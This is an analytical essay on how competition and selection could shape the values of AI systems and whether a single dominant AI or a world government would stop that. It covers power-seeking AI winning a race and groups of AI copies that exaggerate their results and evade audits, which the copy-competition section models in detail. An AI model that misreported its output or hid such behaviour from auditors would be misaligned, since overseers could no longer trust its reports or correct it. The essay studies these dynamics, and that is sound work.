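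The argument depends on how many allies people need. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent, but the chance that at least three are is only 7 percent, which is worse than the odds with a single AI. The systems may also not be independent. If developers use similar data and methods, all ten could be aligned or all ten misaligned, and the advantage of numbers would largely disappear. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that long wars between AI systems could kill human bystanders, and that if such conflict were likely enough, gambling on one AI might be safer.

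Some people want one actor in charge because many actors could each obtain dangerous weapons, fail to cooperate or keep trying to seize control. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists these fears alongside fears about a single authority, which could impose its values permanently, attract ruthless people who want to run it, and turn one mistake into a catastrophe for everyone. A single authority would also be easier to deceive, because fewer outsiders would be looking for flaws in its AI.

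Bales shows how a multipolar world could fail without a war or takeover. In that scenario, AI causes many separate harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks and lower wages, and each makes the others worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the news may find it harder to agree on how to respond to a cyberattack.

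## Whether a single dominant AI would end selection

If one AI came to dominate the world, no rival could replace it, and selection between powers would stop. The dominant system would still have the traits that helped it win, however, and selection might continue within it if it ran many copies that competed for its resources. Even in a world with many powers, selection can leave the mix of values unchanged if everyone is able to copy the strategies that succeed.

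### Traits that predate the victory

Training on scores would have shaped the dominant system long before it became dominant, and a race between projects would add another round of selection. Suppose ten projects could win the race, and two of them have AI systems that seek power for themselves. If this trait makes a project four times as likely to win, those two projects together have 8 chances in 16, so there is a 50 percent chance that the winner has the trait, compared with 20 percent without the advantage. The result of a single round of selection can often be corrected later, but here no competitor would be left to displace the winner.

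Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the problem more generally. Competition can change what the competitors value, so even if someone later ends it and deliberately chooses a future, the competition will already have influenced that choice.

An AI system that gathered power only to protect itself from rivals would have little reason to continue after defeating them, but one that wanted power for its own sake would carry on. If both behaved the same way during the competition, the competition could not have favoured one over the other.

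### Competition among copies

A dominant AI could divide its work among 1,000 groups of copies and, each month, give more computing power to the groups that had produced more. The groups would gradually come to differ as they learned from their work, and a group that expanded would pass its memories on to its new copies. This population would meet all three conditions for selection, even though it had one owner and no outside rival.

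Suppose one group discovers how to exaggerate its results, which makes its computing power grow 5 percent faster each month than that of the other groups. If exaggerating groups start with 0.1 percent of the computing power, they would control half of it after 142 monthly rounds, or about 12 years. If the system reallocated computing power every day, with the same advantage per round, this would take less than five months.

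The system could stop this by giving every group the same resources regardless of output, but then the most productive groups could not expand. It could also audit the groups and shut down those that exaggerate. Catching about 5 percent of the exaggerating groups each month would be enough to make exaggeration decline. However, as with deceptive successors, the groups that hide it best would last longest.

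Another option is to restore the copies to an earlier state, which Assadi suggests as a way to undo drift in an AI's goals. If exaggeration reappeared at 0.1 percent after every reset, yearly resets would keep it below 0.2 percent. But a reset erases useful learning along with the exaggeration, and it only restores the values the system had before, so a system that won by being ruthless would still be ruthless after every reset.

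### Changing which traits are fittest

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks how a civilisation could keep evolution from eliminating what it values. He is concerned that evolution could eliminate "eudaemonic" agents, which enjoy activities such as friendship, art and play for their own sake. In one scenario, human minds run as software and pay specialists to do their arithmetic, then their talking, then their personal decisions. The minds that outsource the most are the most efficient, and eventually no conscious being may be left to enjoy the wealth. In another, minds remain conscious but do dull work without a break, because those that took time off were outcompeted.

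Bostrom considers preventing agents that care mainly about multiplying from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but new traits also come from learning, personal growth and combining parts of different minds. Blocking all of these might require a society that never changed. It also would not help if some members of the original population were already such agents.

Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits are fittest. If agents that give up all leisure produce 25 percent more than the rest, a 20 percent tax on their output cancels the advantage, and the revenue can subsidise eudaemonic agents. He would not tax non-eudaemonic agents out of existence, because many would be harmless or useful. But a country that adopted this policy alone would fall behind its neighbours, and it might abandon the policy once it foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a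 singleton could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

A singleton makes such control possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bostrom says it would also have to regulate competition among its own members so that none of them could overturn its constitution. The host of Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* raises a similar difficulty. If people agree to monitor one another, someone has to enforce the agreement, and someone else has to check the enforcers. A singleton would also have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

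Preventing drift helps people only if the values it preserves are good. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable because no outside world would show its leaders a better way of life. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even a well-meaning AI would be a single point of failure, because if its alignment were subtly wrong, it would have no competitor to put pressure on it and no backup.

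### When rivals can copy one another

Selection among many powers can be weak. Assadi points out that countries keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. This may be because technology changes quickly, so the most advantageous practices change before any can take over. This protection from selection would disappear if technology stopped advancing.

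*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives another reason. The name comes from an argument about certain games, in which the second player can't have a guaranteed win because the first player could use the same strategy. The assumption is that people can match whatever strategy an AI with unwanted goals uses to gain influence, if they have similar resources and AI systems that serve them. Suppose the unwanted AI holds 1 percent of the world's resources and people hold the other 99 percent. If people form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and all of them copy its methods, then by symmetry each group should do as well as the AI on average, so people would keep 99 percent.

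Selection still acts on behaviour in this argument. If saving and expanding is the winning strategy, every agent that lasts will save and expand. But a charity whose goal is to end a disease and an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can both do this, so the covariance in the Price equation is positive for the behaviour and zero for the values behind it.

The argument works only if resources are equally useful for every goal. People also need AI systems that are as capable as their rivals' and do what their owners want. A company whose AI has to wait for human approval at every step doesn't meet this condition, and neither do people who hand their resources to an AI they wrongly trust. Finally, everyone must keep the same values throughout the competition and be willing to put off spending resources on them.

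The argument also assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, which is not true if a war could ruin both. Suppose agents A and B are equally strong, and a war between them would end in ruin half the time and in victory for each a quarter of the time. B values its own control of the world at 10 and every other outcome at 0, so war is worth 2.5 to B. A also values its own control at 10, but it values B's control at 6 because it would much rather live under B than see the world ruined. War is then worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 4 to A, which is less than the 6 it gets by surrendering. B can therefore demand almost everything by threatening war. The same threat from A would fail, because B would rather fight than surrender. Selection would then favour agents that care less about ruin.

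### The cost of holding values

An agent that spends resources on anything besides growth can fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two agents earn the same return on their investments, but one spends 1 percent of its resources each year on what it values and the other spends nothing. The first agent's size relative to the second falls by 1 percent each year, so it halves in about 69 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99).

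| Yearly spending on values | Years for relative size to halve | Relative size after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7 | 0.003% |

The spending agent can fall behind without becoming poorer. If investments return 3 percent a year, its wealth grows 3.8-fold in 69 years, while its rival's grows 7.7-fold. Bostrom distinguishes this relative decline from extinction but considers both disasters, because the rival uses up space and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He also doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property forever.

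In the talk *Can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the hardest version of this problem is that good values might have inherent disadvantages in competition. In the interview, Assadi attributes one reply to the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that an agent can acquire resources as fast as anyone else and save them until it is safe from its rivals. Such an agent would not fall behind while it waited. But the plan works only if the competition eventually ends and the agent still wants the same things when it does. It also provides no help to anyone who needs it before then.

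Competition might support some values. In a December 2025 keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, Beren Millidge argued that human values evolved through Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short, and so are not arbitrary. This is evidence that competition can produce values worth having, but it doesn't show that competition among AI systems would keep them. Bostrom gives one reason to doubt that it would. Animals and people may use displays that take a lot of effort or resources, including art and humour, partly to prove qualities that are hard to observe. Future minds could hire auditors to verify those qualities using fewer resources, just as lenders rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

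### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but nobody could coordinate the whole world to prevent the change. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

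Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but have unwanted long-run effects. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a world government. In the 1970s, for example, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and drew lots for fishing spots. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broad enough to include a stable alliance of powers, so it covers the first condition and much of the second.

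The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which lets a group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers had no ships to reach them. In the interview, however, Assadi accepts that secure borders may not be enough where territory is still unclaimed. If whoever reaches a star first keeps it forever, the groups most intent on claiming stars could end up with most of them.

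The conditions give a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

In Assadi's model, competition will decide the future if none of the three conditions holds. Multiplying the probabilities that each condition fails gives only a lower bound, because competition might still decide the future when one of them holds, for instance if a world government governs badly. Probabilities of 60 percent, 50 percent and one third would give 10 percent, roughly the figure Assadi reaches in the interview. The calculation leaves out extinction and seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. Someone who gave those a combined probability of 20 percent would multiply the result by 0.8.

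Assadi concludes that people can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold, though they need not be very confident in any particular one. Someone who gives each condition a 78 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones fail gets a lower bound of about 1 percent (0.22³) on the chance of an evolutionary future.

The formula also assumes that competition leads to an evolutionary future unless one of the three conditions prevents it. If strategy-stealing worked well enough, people could compete indefinitely and still get much of what they wanted, so the true probability could be lower than the supposed bound. The bound is therefore most convincing to someone who expects strategy-stealing to fail, perhaps because holding values puts competitors at a disadvantage.

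Assadi does not recommend rushing to create a world government, because it could become a tyranny. He is more hopeful about multilateral coordination, which would also reduce the risk of war. Under one proposal, countries would deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty.

### Agents that expect different conventions

Some dangers of a multipolar world do not come from selection. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers developers who separately train their agents to behave fairly. Many conventions can be both fair and stable, but an agent that follows one may do very badly against an agent that follows another.

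For example, suppose pairs of agents often want the same resource. If one takes it and the other gives way, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 1. Both get 0 if both give way, and −5 if both insist. One developer teaches its agents that whoever asked first goes first, and another teaches that the more urgent task goes first. Each developer's agents average 2 points among themselves. When agents from different developers meet, the two rules favor the same agent half the time if the rules are unrelated. In a quarter of meetings both agents insist, and in another quarter both give way. The average is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × (−5) + 0.25 × 0, or −0.25 points.

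These losses occur even if nobody copies or replaces any agent. Selection could reduce them, because whichever rule was more common would score higher and spread until all the agents shared it. But that rule would spread because it was common, whether or not it was fairer, and a few collisions could do great damage before that happened. Trivedi and colleagues add that AI systems often deal with one another anonymously or through intermediaries, which weakens the repeated dealings and reputations that help cooperation spread.

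Clifton describes a similar problem with beliefs. Suppose carrying out a threat would cost the target 100, while giving in would cost it 20. The target should give in only if it thinks the other agent is more than 20 percent likely to be committed to the threat. If a committed agent believes the target's estimate is 30 percent when it is actually 10 percent, the agent makes the threat, the target refuses, and both suffer. If the two agents shared one estimate, either the target would give in or the other agent would see that threatening was pointless.

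One commenter replied that these problems arise only when agents don't know whom they are dealing with. Another answered that agents can know a lot about each other and still fail to coordinate. Clifton suggests that developers could build a single agent together or agree on how all their agents will behave. If rivals won't agree to that, they could at least agree in advance on how their agents will bargain and form estimates when the stakes are highest.
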